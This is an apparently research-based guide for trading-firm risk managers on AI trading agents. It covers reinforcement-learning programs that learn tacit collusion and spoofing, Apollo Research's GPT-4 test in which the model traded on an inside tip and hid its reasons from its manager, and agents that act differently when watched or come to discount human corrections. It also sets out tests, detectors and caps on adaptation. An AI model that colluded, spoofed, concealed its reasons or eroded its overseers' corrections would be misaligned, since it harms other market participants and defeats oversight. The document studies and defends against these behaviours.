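Suppose two traders both know that a contract priced at $100 will pay out $110 tonight, and that every 1,000 contracts they buy raises the price by $1. (These numbers are illustrative.) Their profits depend on how much each one buys:

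| | First trader buys | Second trader buys | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 3,333 | 3,333 | $106.67 | $11,111 each |
| Both hold back | 2,500 | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 each |
| Only the second holds back | 3,750 | 2,500 | $106.25 | $14,063 and $9,375 |

When both traders hold back, each earns 12.5% more, at the expense of the people who sell to them for $105.00 instead of $106.67. The price also ends up further from the true value of $110. But each trader could earn still more by buying more while the other holds back, so human traders usually need an agreement, or a threat of retaliation, to prevent this.

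Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put two reinforcement-learning programs in roughly this position. In each round, the programs trade a new short-lived contract, like an option about to expire, and both know its final value. A noise trader buys or sells at random. A group of investors ignores the news and buys when the price is below its long-run average and sells when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the programs and the noise trader.

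The programs use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's true value and the current true value. On the grid that Dou and colleagues used, the table has 46,500 entries. After each round, the program changes one of them:

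Q_new = 0.99 × Q_old + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best Q in the next situation)

Early on, the programs choose most orders at random. Over time, they increasingly choose the order with the highest Q. Neither program has information about the other or can communicate with it. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, each continuing until neither strategy had changed for a million rounds.

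In the main experiments, the noise trader's orders had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 100 units. The paper's formulas imply that a program's typical order is a little over 100 units, so the noise is negligible at 0.1 and about as large as a program's order at 100.

With little noise, the programs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, roughly three quarters of the way to the profit of a perfect cartel. Both began by trading aggressively, because large orders looked best while both were choosing at random. Their profits then fell, and so did the Q-values of large orders. They learned from occasional random choices that smaller orders earned more after rounds in which the price had moved only moderately. Once both held back after such rounds, the price kept moving moderately, which reinforced the habit. Both still traded aggressively after a large price move, which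 worked as a punishment.

To check this explanation, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order to sessions that had already settled. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's typical trade produced no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all produced a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next round and a weaker one in the round after. When the researchers hid the last round's price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the programs were using the price to monitor each other, although no one had programmed them to.

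When there is a lot of noise, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did, and the programs did not react to such shocks. They still earned more than competitors would, because of a flaw in how they learn. If a program places a large order and the noise trader happens to trade in the same direction, the program takes a heavy loss and sharply lowers Q, its estimate of that order's value. It then stops choosing the order, so the estimate stays too low. A lucky result raises Q too far, but the program keeps choosing the order and so corrects the error. Large orders are the most exposed to noise, so both programs wrongly abandon them, and each benefits from the other's mistake. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". It also appeared at low noise when few investors ignored the news, because prices are then less informative.

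In both cases, more collusion came with lower liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors. The effects were modest. With little noise, each program earned about 54 per round, and the investors who ignored the news lost about 108. By the paper's formulas, two competing programs would have earned about 49 each, so those investors would have lost most of that money even without collusion.

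### Would it happen in a real market?

The most obvious objection is how long the sessions took to settle, which was between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. An agent that made one decision a day would need about 79,000 years to reach the lower figure. At one decision per second, it would need more than three years of trading to reach the lower figure and about 8,500 years to reach the upper one.

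Firms can train agents in simulated markets before using them, which weakens this objection. An entire experiment took at most six hours on 400 processor cores. But the programs in these experiments learned alongside each other, while rival firms would train their agents separately. A punishment strategy works only if the other agent responds to it in the right way, and the experiments do not show that agents trained separately would collude in the same market.

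Real markets differ in other ways too. Nobody knows a contract's final value, positions carry over from one day to the next, and there are usually more than two informed traders. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of programs from two towards nine, collusion weakened. They describe the work as a proof of concept. In July 2025 they listed its status as "revise and resubmit" at the *American Economic Review*, so it had not yet completed peer review there.

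Whether this behaviour should be called collusion is also disputed. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the abstract of Dou and colleagues' paper rules out any agreement, communication or intent. His objection is reasonable in ordinary language, especially for the high-noise case, in which the programs are just making the same mistake. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results: the traders earn more than competition would allow, and each could gain in the short run by deviating, at the others' expense. Sellers get a worse price whether or not this is called collusion, and Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcement may miss it because enforcement focuses on communication or shared intent.

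The high-noise route seems more plausible for the example agent because its daily results are mostly noise, and a few unlucky days could easily lead it to avoid a good trade. Deliberate caution by the firm can have a similar effect. Dou and colleagues represent the learning bias as an excessive charge for noise that grows with the square of the trade's size, the same form as the risk charge in a mean-variance reward. If every informed firm adopts a large risk charge, they will all trade less on what they know, and prices will be less informative. That is no reason for a firm to drop its risk charge, but it means unusually cautious trading is poor evidence of collusion.

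### Testing for retaliation

A risk manager can turn these experiments into a test. They place the agent in a simulated market with one or more other learning agents and let them all trade until their behaviour settles. They then force one of the others to trade 10% more than usual for a single round, and compare the agent's next few orders with those in an identical run without the increase. The agent fails if it repeatedly responds to the extra trading by trading aggressively at a cost to itself.

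The simulated contract needs a new, independent value in each round, as in the paper. Otherwise the agent may have a good reason to react to the last price, because that price helps predict the next one.

This test will not detect the high-noise form, in which nobody retaliates. To detect that form, the firm can force its own agent to place larger orders for a while. In the paper's high-noise setting, a program that did this earned more in that round and suffered no reprisal. If the firm's agent also consistently earns more without reprisal, even after the firm deducts its risk charge, it has probably stopped placing large orders too early. The firm has a selfish reason to check, since such an agent misses out on profit.

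Removing the last price from the agent's memory ended the collusion at low noise, but Dou and colleagues warn against relying on memory limits as a remedy, because simpler algorithms may be more prone to the learning bias. It seems better to train the agent against varied opponents, not just copies of itself, and to repeat the tests as the agent changes. Opponent shaping by rivals' agents is another reason to repeat the tests.

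### Agents that discover spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply and demand. Suppose the example agent wants to buy 200 contracts. It first offers to sell several thousand at slightly above the market price. Other traders see the offer, expect the price to fall and lower their own prices. The agent buys its 200 contracts for $50 less than it would otherwise have paid, then cancels the large offer. It has made $10,000, and its reward treats this exactly like $10,000 from a good forecast. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

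A profit of that size is a quarter of the agent's average daily gain but tiny compared with the $630,000 standard deviation of its daily results, so the firm would be unlikely to notice it in the profits.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) summarises two simulations in which agents learned to spoof. In one, a reinforcement-learning trader whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing, provided it could both place and cancel limit orders, which are orders to trade only at a stated price or better. In the other, a generative model that placed orders learned to spoof and to make its spoofing look like legitimate market making. Neither result shows how often this would happen on a real exchange, but both make it unsafe to assume that an agent will spoof only if someone teaches it to.

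Both groups also found ways to counter spoofing. The researchers working with the generative model trained a second model to detect spoofing, and eventually the first model could avoid detection only by becoming an honest market maker. For the reinforcement-learning trader, Byrd built a detector from known spoofing strategies and used it during training to discourage sequences of actions that resembled them, which greatly reduced spoofing. Byrd co-wrote the summary, so it is not an independent assessment of that method.

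A detector trained on known strategies may also miss new ones, and an agent that keeps updating has an incentive to find them. The firm should therefore use one detector in training and a different one for surveillance, and keep the second detector's results out of the agent's reward. Otherwise, a fall in alerts could mean either that the agent has stopped spoofing or that it has learned to spoof in ways the detector misses.

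A simpler solution for many agents is to remove their ability to cancel orders. The example agent trades once a day and only needs to choose its target positions. A separate program with fixed rules can place the orders, so the agent cannot post an offer it does not mean to fill. This does not work for a market-making agent, which has to cancel and replace its quotes constantly.

A high cancellation rate proves little by itself, because honest market makers also cancel a large share of their orders. Surveillance has to look for more suspicious patterns, such as the agent repeatedly placing a large order on one side of the market and cancelling it just after trading on the other side. The firm can also replay the agent's trades in a simulator without the orders it later cancelled. If the agent's purchases become noticeably more expensive in the simulation, the cancelled orders were helping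 to move the price.

The firm needs to run these checks on all its agents together, because one agent could place the misleading offers while another buys, and neither would look suspicious alone. Kurshan and colleagues propose combining order data across the firm for this reason, and suggest that regulators do the same across firms.

### Inside information and the limits of instructions

Unlike these traders, an agent built on a large language model has usually been trained on text about market rules, but it may still break them. The best-known demonstration dates from 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader at a simulated company. The model was under pressure to improve its results when it received an inside tip about a coming merger. It traded on the tip despite knowing that management disapproved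 of insider trading, and hid the real reason for the trade when reporting to its manager.

GPT-4 is several generations old, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often current models would do the same. But its design is still useful as a test. A firm can plant a fake tip among its agent's inputs, vary the pressure to make money, and compare the agent's trades and explanations with those from runs without a tip. Passing the test is only partly reassuring because, as Breeden noted, there is evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

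The concealment matters to a risk manager as much as the trade, because it means the firm cannot use the agent's own account of its reasons as evidence of compliance. The firm needs a separate record of every document and message the agent received, with the time and source of each. Because the agent may not follow a rule against using confidential information, the firm should also filter the agent's inputs so that no such information from other parts of the firm reaches it.

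Hall saw some hope in training agents on the rules directly. He pointed to a technique Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model learns to judge and revise its own answers against a written "constitution". He suggested that regulators or trading venues could require agents like Flo to include their rule books, and expected that each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own models.

For a self-updating agent, this training has to continue, because catastrophic forgetting can erase rules too. After every update, the firm can test the agent on a fixed set of rule-based cases and on new cases it has not seen. Hall also wanted tests of whether an agent values compliance itself or only avoids getting caught. The firm can give the agent the same chance to gain by breaking a rule in two versions, one in which a monitor appears to be watching and one in which it does not. An agent that complies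 only in the first version has learned to avoid getting caught.

### Why similar agents sell at the same time

Herding can do damage even if every agent follows the rules and none of them reacts to the others, because they may all receive the same information and draw the same conclusion.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how alike they are. Suppose 20 agents each place a daily order in the same contract, with a standard deviation of $10 million. If c is the correlation between any two agents' orders, the standard deviation of their combined order is:

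$10 million × √(20 + 20 × 19 × c)

With unrelated orders (c = 0), this comes to about $45 million, because most purchases and sales offset each other. With a correlation of 0.5 it is $145 million, and with identical orders it is $200 million. Each agent's individual risk is the same in all three cases, so no firm would see the difference in its own risk report.

Agents can become alike in several ways. They may buy data from the same vendor, so one wrong price reaches all of them. They may run on the same commercial language model, which the vendor can change for all its customers on the same day. Hall also expected competition to make firms' trading models more alike, because once the industry agrees on the best way to build one, firms have little financial reason to invest in a different approach. He acknowledged that agents with different data, settings and time horizons could produce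 a market as diverse as today's, and thought AI might increase diversity at first and reduce it later.

Experiments with language models have not yet settled whether agents that trade alike make markets less stable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models' trading strategies varied less than people's and relied more on fundamental value, and that the models did not reproduce the large price bubbles that human traders create in such experiments. This behaviour stabilises a market if the models' shared estimate of value is right, but is dangerous if the estimate is wrong.

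Lee (2026) repeated a laboratory study of herding with 32 AI traders in place of people. Each trader's decision was the average response of the same four language models. The traders relied mostly on their own private information instead of following earlier trades, but instructions that explicitly told them to maximise profit could lead them to herd.

In one version of Lee's experiment, the traders knew there was a 95% chance that an earlier trade came from somebody with information, while the market maker put that chance at only 14%. The price therefore moved too little after each trade, which made copying the last trader profitable. A more profitable agent might herd more in such a market, so better performance would not solve the problem of herding. The study does not show what happens when all the agents read the same data feed, because it gave each trader a private signal.

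Central banks are now studying herding more directly. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers. The project will compare them with agents that follow simple fixed rules, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, see whether they amplify shocks under stress, and test interventions. It was still under way when BIS announced it in June 2026, and the announcement gave no results, so it is not yet evidence for or against herding.

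### What happens when everyone retrains together

Retraining can make agents sell together even if they traded differently before. Suppose 20 firms each hold $50 million of the same futures contract and set their positions with the mean-variance formula, which makes the best position inversely proportional to the variance. A shock then doubles the contract's annual volatility from 10% to 20%. This data drift triggers retraining at all 20 firms on the same evening. Because the variance has quadrupled, each new model's target position is a quarter as large, and the next morning the firms try to sell a combined $750 million.

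Suppose every $250 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. The price falls by 3% if the firms sell in one day, or by 0.3% a day to about the same level if they spread the sales evenly over ten days. The two cases differ mainly in what the agents learn next.

Variance depends on the square of each day's move. One fall of 3% contributes 3² = 9 to the sum of squares, while ten falls of 0.3% contribute only 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. If the agents estimate variance over 20 days, the single fall raises their estimate by about 28%, and their formulas call for another $55 million or so of sales. With the sales spread out, the estimate rises by only about 3%, and the further sales come to about $7 million. (All of these numbers are illustrative, and in both cases the selling dies out. With a shorter window or a thinner market, the second wave would be larger.)

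A firm can choose its retraining dates at random, for example by waiting between zero and nine trading days after a trigger. It cannot arrange a timetable with its competitors, and trying to could create legal problems. Random dates also make the firm harder to exploit, because rivals who know that many agents retrain at the end of each month can sell the day before.

The drawback is that the firm keeps its old positions while it waits, and the trigger may have fired because those positions had become dangerous. At 20% volatility, the example agent would have a daily standard deviation of about $1.26 million, twice the usual amount. The firm would do better to retrain promptly and move to the new positions gradually, cutting the old ones faster if losses reach a set level. Even then, the firm bears the cost of waiting while other traders get most of the benefit. A firm has little reason to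 accept much delay unless its competitors do the same, which is a reason for regulators to set a common expectation.

A firm cannot see its rivals' models, but it can estimate how crowded its agent's trades might be. It can build several versions of the agent with different data vendors, language models and training windows, then test them all in the same stressed market. If nearly every version sells the same contract on the same day, other firms' agents may well do so too. The firm can then run 20 copies of its agent in a simulator where their orders move the price, and measure how far the price falls before the selling stops. Hall recommended deliberately searching for difficult scenarios, because a neural network may not respond smoothly between tested cases.

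### Could the reward include the public interest?

Breeden raised the possibility that agents' objective functions could include public policy goals. In the notation used for rewards, this would be:

R = profit − k × H

Here H is the harm to the market, and k sets how much that harm reduces the agent's reward. The penalty is attractive because it addresses the agent's incentive to cause harm, whereas surveillance only catches harm after the agent has learned to cause it. However, H is difficult to measure.

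Dou and colleagues' measures are easy to calculate in a simulation. Their pricing error is the gap between the contract's average price and its true value, and their measure of informativeness compares informed orders with random ones. In a real market, nobody knows the true value at the time or can reliably tell which orders are informed.

Even where the harm is visible, it is hard to assign to one agent. In the retraining example, each of the 20 firms causes one twentieth of a 3% fall, or 0.15%. The contract's ordinary daily standard deviation at that point is about 1.26%. A firm would need about 280 such days, which are rare, to distinguish a 0.15% effect from zero at two standard errors. A reward based on such an imprecise estimate would mostly add noise to the agent's training.

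The goals can also conflict. An informative price should move quickly when news arrives, and the collusion experiments suggest that informed agents help it do so by trading aggressively. But if H is volatility, the agent is penalized for trading this way. It might learn to stop trading whenever the market becomes turbulent, which would lower its penalty but leave fewer buyers for the people who most need to sell.

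Some harms are close enough to the agent's own actions to measure reasonably well. A firm can estimate how far its orders move the price, what share of trading they make up and how often it cancels them. It makes sense to penalize price impact in the agent's reward, which good trading-cost models partly do already, and to set fixed limits on its share of trading and its cancellations. Effects on liquidity and stability across the whole market are better studied in simulations like Logos, where a central bank can change every agent at once and see what happens to the price.

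## Limits on how fast and how far the agent may change

Limits on adaptation cover both speed, which is how much the agent changes in one update or one day, and distance, which is how much it has changed in total since the validated version.

### Measuring speed and distance

| Measure | Unit | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of the step in the policy's weights | Speed |
| Data window or decay factor | Days of data | Speed |
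| KL divergence | A pure number, zero for identical policies | Speed, or distance from the validated version |
| Difference in positions on test markets | Dollars, or % of the validated version's positions | Speed, or distance from the validated version |

The learning rate and the data window are easy to set, but they affect the agent's behaviour only indirectly, through its weights and data. The same change in the weights can alter the agent's orders drastically or not at all. KL divergence and position differences measure the change in behaviour directly.

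KL divergence compares the probabilities with which two versions choose each action in the same situation:

KL = sum over all actions of p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

Suppose the validated version buys 30% of the time, holds 50% and sells 20%, while the updated version buys 50%, holds 40% and sells 10%. The KL divergence between them is about 0.10.

If the action is a position size that follows a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, the formula becomes:

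KL = (difference in means)² / (2σ²)

How far a KL cap lets the agent move depends on how much the agent randomises its actions. If the example agent varies its position size at random with a standard deviation σ of 10% of the usual size, a KL divergence of 0.01 lets its average position move by about 1.4%. If σ is 50%, the same KL divergence allows a move of about 7%. For an agent with no randomness, any change gives an infinite KL divergence. A KL cap therefore does little to limit the change in position in money terms unless the firm also fixes σ.

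The firm can measure the change in dollars by keeping a fixed set of test markets, for example 100 days of past and invented data that include several crises. It gives both versions the same data and the same starting positions, then compares the positions they want. Suppose the validated version wants to be long $40 million of bond futures and short $20 million of oil futures, and the updated version wants $50 million and $5 million. The difference is $10 million + $15 million = $25 million, or 42% of the validated version's $60 million. (These numbers, and the caps below, are illustrative.)

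### How quickly a decay factor replaces old data

Many trading models use all past data but give less weight to older days. A common rule for estimating variance is:

new estimate = 0.94 × old estimate + 0.06 × (today's return)²

The weight on each observation shrinks by 6% per trading day, so it halves in ln(0.5) / ln(0.94) ≈ 11.2 days. The last 20 days carry about 71% of the total weight. The estimate is about as precise as a plain average over 32 days.

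Thirty-two days of data is enough to estimate volatility to within about 12%, if returns are normally distributed, but far too little to estimate average profit. The example agent's daily profit has a standard deviation of $630,000, so a 32-day average has a standard error of about $111,000, nearly three times the $40,000 average daily profit being estimated. An agent can therefore reasonably update its estimate of risk much faster than its view of which trades make money.

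A longer data window reduces noise but includes more data from outdated market conditions. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) proves a version of this trade-off for agents that learn a model of a changing system. Part of the error in an agent's predicted performance comes from uncertainty, and part comes from drift in the data it has kept. The drift part does not depend on the policy, so the agent has to discard old data to reduce it and cannot do so by acting differently.

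Suppose the agent's true average daily profit is falling by $160 a day, which would take it from $40,000 to zero in a year. Averaging over a window of n days gives a standard error of $630,000 / √n and a bias of about $160 × n / 2. The combined error is smallest at about 315 days, but it is still typically about $43,000, more than the daily profit the agent started with. No window lets this agent track a fading strategy from its profits alone, and a window much shorter than 315 days makes the error larger.

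### What a trust region guarantees

A trust region limits how much a new policy may differ from the current one. The agent needs this limit because it has to judge the new policy from data it collected with the old one. That data becomes less relevant as the two policies diverge, since the new policy leads the agent into different situations.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved the following bound:

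J_new ≥ L − C × KL_max, where C = 4εγ / (1 − γ)²

J_new is the new policy's true performance, which is the total of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. L is the agent's estimate of that performance, assuming the new policy would meet the same situations as the old one. KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any situation. The discount factor γ sets how much each later day counts, and ε is the most by which any single action can be better or worse than the old policy's average.

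The estimate L correctly counts the effect of the new policy's first departure from the old one. It is wrong only when the new policy departs again in a situation the first departure led to. If the chance of a departure on any day is α, the error is therefore proportional to α², which is never larger than the KL divergence.

If the agent always chooses the policy with the highest value of L − C × KL_max, its true performance cannot fall. The agent can always keep the old policy, whose value equals its true performance, so the chosen policy must do at least as well.

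This guarantee, that the new policy is at least as good as the old one, applies only in the market that produced the data. It requires rewards and market responses to follow fixed probabilities, so it no longer applies if volatility doubles the next morning. It also requires the exact value of each action, which the example agent can only estimate from its noisy profits.

The practical method weakens the guarantee further. Schulman and colleagues found that the theoretical value of C would make the steps very small, so they dropped the penalty and capped the KL divergence of each update at 0.01 in all their experiments. They applied the cap to the average divergence across situations instead of the maximum, which was too hard to compute.

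At a cap of 0.01, the bound rules out almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 × ε, so the bound allows a loss of up to 396 × ε, minus whatever gain the agent estimates. But the weights on all future days add up to 100, so no policy could be worse by more than 100 × ε, even without a cap. The support for 0.01 comes from experiments in which simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk, and a program learned to play Atari games. In the robot tasks, a similar method with a fixed penalty instead of a cap never learned to hop or walk forward. These results are good evidence that capping the change in behaviour is a sensible way to set the size of an update, but they are no evidence that 0.01 is safe for trading.

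*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives a limit on how much worse a single capped update can make the agent, but the agent can still get worse by up to that amount at every update. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for training language models and includes an inequality that converts a KL cap into a limit on changes in action probabilities. For example, if the KL divergence is at most 0.01, the probability of any action or group of actions can change by at most about 7 percentage points.

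### How small updates add up

Suppose the agent's position size follows a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, and each update has a KL cap of 0.01. One update can then move the average position by √(2 × 0.01) × σ, or 0.141σ. Twenty updates in the same direction move it by 2.83σ, so the KL divergence from the starting policy is:

2.83² / 2 = 4

After 20 equal daily updates in the same direction, each at the cap of 0.01, the policy's KL divergence from the original is 4, or 400 times the cap, because KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps (0.01 × 20² = 4). The original policy would have chosen a position as large as the new average only about once in 430 days. A risk manager who added up the daily figures would get 0.20 and conclude that the policy had changed little.

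If the updates instead go up or down at random, the average KL divergence after 20 of them is only 0.20. Comparing how far the agent has moved overall with the sum of its daily changes therefore helps show whether it is moving steadily in one direction or mostly reacting to noise.

The firm needs a second cap, on the total change from the validated version. A cap of 0.5 lets the average position move by one standard deviation. If the agent's position size has a standard deviation of 10%, its average can rise or fall by 10%. Updates of the maximum size in one direction would reach the cap after seven days, and the updater would then have to reject or shrink any change that would cross it. The firm must not reset the reference point to the current version whenever the agent reaches the cap, because the cap would then no longer limit the total change. The reference point should move only when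 a new version has passed the full tests.

Both caps should apply to the worst test market as well as to the average. If positions change by 40% in five crisis markets and not at all in the other 95, the average change is only 2%. Schulman and colleagues' switch from limiting the maximum change to limiting the average can hide large changes in the same way. This matters more in trading than in their robot tasks because the rare situations are often the expensive ones.

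ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) warned that small changes from recalibration could add up to a material change in a model's output that nobody had tested. For example, raising every position by 2% a night makes the portfolio 49% larger after 20 nights. ESMA told firms to manage this risk and repeated the warning in its discussion of AI.

ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Under the EU's trading rules, firms must retest the algorithm after such a change, and ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes for which it is good practice to consider retesting. Read literally, this could require nightly tests for an agent that learns every night. A more workable reading is that the firm approves a range of updates in advance, tests the agent throughout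 that range, and treats any update outside it as material. ESMA does not endorse this reading or give a number for the range, and it describes the briefing as non-binding in its announcement.

### How EU banking rules measure a material change

Banking regulation does set numerical thresholds for model changes. EU banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses if their supervisor approves them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025) sets out which later changes need new approval.

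The bank calculates its risk figures with and without the change. If no relevant figure moves by at least 1% on the first day, the change is not material on quantitative grounds. Otherwise the bank repeats the comparison for 15 consecutive business days and uses the largest effect. These thresholds apply:

| Effect of the change | Total market-risk figure | Any single relevant risk figure |
|---|---|---|
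| Material: needs approval | Up 15% or more, or down 10% or more | Up 20% or more, or down 15% or more |
| Not material: needs notice with full documentation | Up 10–15%, or down 5–10% | Up 15–20%, or down 10–15% |

Some changes are material regardless of their measured effect, such as a switch to a fundamentally different way of calculating expected shortfall. The bank normally has to notify its supervisor of non-material changes four weeks in advance.

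A trading firm could copy the method by running the validated and current versions over the same 15 days and comparing the expected shortfall of the positions they choose. With a 15% threshold, the example agent's expected shortfall could rise from $1.43 million to about $1.64 million before the change counted as material. The firm should reconsider which direction gets the stricter threshold. The banking rules are stricter about decreases because a lower risk figure reduces the capital a bank must hold, but for a trading agent, an increase in risk is usually the greater danger.

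To keep small changes from adding up unchecked, the regulation requires supervisors to treat several related changes as one. Without this rule, a bank could raise a risk figure by 0.9% sixteen times, staying under the 1% screen each time, for a total increase of more than 15%. But banks do not have to report minor adjustments needed for day-to-day maintenance within methods the supervisor has already approved. An agent's nightly updates might seem to qualify for this exemption, so a trading firm that adopts these thresholds should not adopt the exemption.

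These thresholds have little practical history because they belong to new market-risk rules that the European Commission has postponed until 1 January 2027. Changes to the older generation of models come under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), which Regulation 2015/942 extended to market risk. The Commission adopted temporary adjustments to the new rules in June 2026, but in August the EU's banking regulator, EBA (2026), noted that Parliament and the Council were still examining them. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, reported in October that the relief had done little to encourage European banks to use internal models.

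Experience with credit models suggests that thresholds can also be too strict. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026), the EBA found that the large number of changes classed as material had strained supervisors' resources, and proposed amendments to speed up approvals. A trading firm whose agent reaches its distance cap every week would strain its reviewers in the same way, and they might start approving new versions without looking closely.

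### Leaving enough time to notice a change

The distance cap works only if the firm's distance measure captures the changes that matter. An agent could behave normally on all 100 test markets but badly in a market unlike any of them. The firm then depends on people or other monitors to notice, so the agent should not be able to change materially before they can react.

Let D be the KL divergence that the firm considers material, δ the cap on each update, and n the number of updates the agent makes while the monitors notice a problem and somebody decides what to do. In the worst case, all the updates go in the same direction, and the total KL divergence is δ × n². This must stay below D, so:

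δ ≤ D / n²

Suppose D is 0.5, the monitors need 15 trading days and the decision takes another five. With one update a day, n is 20 and δ can be at most 0.5 / 400 = 0.00125, an eighth of the usual 0.01. If the agent updated once an hour around the clock, n would be 480 and the cap would fall to about 0.000002. A cap on each update therefore does little to limit the total change unless the firm also limits the number of updates.

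Under the formula, halving the time to notice and decide lets each update have four times the KL divergence, or move positions twice as far. Monitoring profits alone is far too slow. If the agent's strategy stopped working, its profits would take about four years to fall two standard errors below the expected level. That delay would put n at about 1,000 and practically freeze the agent. Firms therefore need to monitor behaviour and data directly, where a change can show up within days.

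### The cost of changing slowly

Slow adaptation is a disadvantage when the market really does change. In the earlier shock, for example, annual volatility doubles and the best position under the mean-variance formula falls to a quarter of its usual size.

| Agent 20 trading days after the shift | Position (usual = 1) | Score, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Decay factor of 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
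| Decay factor of 0.99 | 0.65 | −1.90 |
| Position held within 10% of the validated version's | 0.90 | −7.20 |

The score is the mean-variance reward, so an agent that does not trade scores zero. The distance cap does the most harm here because it forces the agent to keep positions that have become much too large.

A firm can avoid most of this drawback by separating the choice of trades from the total size of the portfolio. The learned policy chooses the trades, changes slowly and stays within its caps. A fixed rule then shrinks all positions in proportion when volatility rises. The firm tests this rule along with the validated version of the policy, and the agent cannot change it. The firm measures the policy's distance from the validated version before applying the rule. Because all positions shrink together, the firm does not remove a hedge while keeping the position it protects. Many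 firms could still sell at once, so they may still need to spread large reductions over several days.

This arrangement helps with changes in risk, but not when different trades become profitable. If momentum strategies stop working and the policy may move by only one standard deviation, the agent will keep making losing trades until the firm approves a new version. Theory confirms that some loss of performance is unavoidable. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) studies drones that provide emergency communications as their task changes. It bounds how far their performance falls short of the best policy at each moment, and the bound depends on the total change in the environment. The proof assumes that updates stay within a trust region and that the total change is finite, but nothing guarantees a limit on how much markets will change.

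### Forgetting crises and losing the ability to learn

Fast learning has the opposite drawback, because the agent soon forgets past crises. With a decay factor of 0.94, a crisis day keeps about 0.04% of its original weight after six months, compared with 28% for a factor of 0.99. In this simple model, a risk manager can calculate from the decay factor how fast the agent forgets.

A neural network forgets less predictably, so neither Hall's warning about catastrophic forgetting nor evidence from other fields provides a usable limit on how fast a particular trading agent may change. The firm has to do its own measuring, by running the agent on the same crisis markets after every update. If the agent's positions in those markets drift while its behaviour in calm markets stays the same, it is probably learning too fast or training on too little old data.

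Researchers call this the trade-off between stability (preserving old lessons) and plasticity (learning new ones). A common remedy for forgetting is to keep mixing old examples into the training data. The firm in our example could reserve a fixed share of the agent's data each evening, perhaps a tenth, for past crises. This would be an exception to the advice to discard old data in a changing system. Last year's ordinary trading costs may be misleading today, but a crash from decades ago still shows how large losses can become.

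A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new experience. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, cite research showing that this can happen gradually in deep networks trained continually. In the drone study, random noise is added to the network to try to restore plasticity, but the study's bound on performance gets worse as the total noise increases.

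Wang, Dorchen and Jin see a greater danger in agents that can modify how they learn. For example, an agent that updates on both its profits and corrections from people may gradually give the corrections less weight if they tend to reduce its reward. It would still trade well and pass its usual tests, but the same amount of correction would change it much less. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile and doesn't understand what it is doing, as long as it keeps the changes that raise its reward.

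This position paper does not report failures in deployed agents. It includes a small synthetic study in which visible performance stays almost the same while correction becomes less effective. The argument is plausible for an agent that can edit its own update rule, but much weaker for one whose learning rate and training procedure are fixed.

One of their proposals is easy to adapt into a test. The firm keeps a fixed batch of corrections, such as 50 situations in which the agent should have held a smaller position. It copies the validated and current versions of the agent, trains both copies on the batch in the same way, and compares the results. If the validated version cuts its positions by 30% and the current version by only 12%, the current version has lost 60% of its response to correction. A distance cap would miss this, because the two versions might trade identically before the training.

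Caps on how fast and how far the agent can change slow down repairs as much as mistakes. They should therefore apply to the agent's updater but not to the people responsible for the agent, who must be able to restore the validated version in one step.

### Limits on memory, prompts and code

Counting edits is a poor way to measure how much an agent built on a large language model has changed. Deleting the word "not" from an instruction can reverse the agent's behaviour, while rewriting a whole page may have no effect. The firm should limit edits and also compare the agent's decisions on the test markets before and after each one.

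That comparison takes many runs, because a language model may give different answers to the same input. If the agent chooses between buying, holding and selling, and the firm runs each version 20 times, chance alone produces an average KL divergence of about 0.10 between two identical versions. With 1,000 runs each, this falls to about 0.002. The firm therefore needs roughly 1,000 runs of each version to apply a cap of 0.01.

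For memory, which notes the agent retrieves matters more than how many it stores. An agent with 500 notes that adds five a day changes only 1% of its memory daily. But if it retrieves ten notes for each decision and favours recent ones, all ten could come from the last two days. The firm can cap the number of recent notes in each decision, for example at three out of ten, and reserve some places for notes on past crises. This has roughly the same effect as a longer data window in a numerical model.

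Prompts need a fixed part for the agent's goals and rules, which only people can edit, and a separate part that the agent can revise. Changes to strategy code need the strictest treatment. ESMA says firms should consider retesting an algorithm after a change to how it determines price, timing or quantity, so the firm should treat any such edit as material, however few lines it changes.

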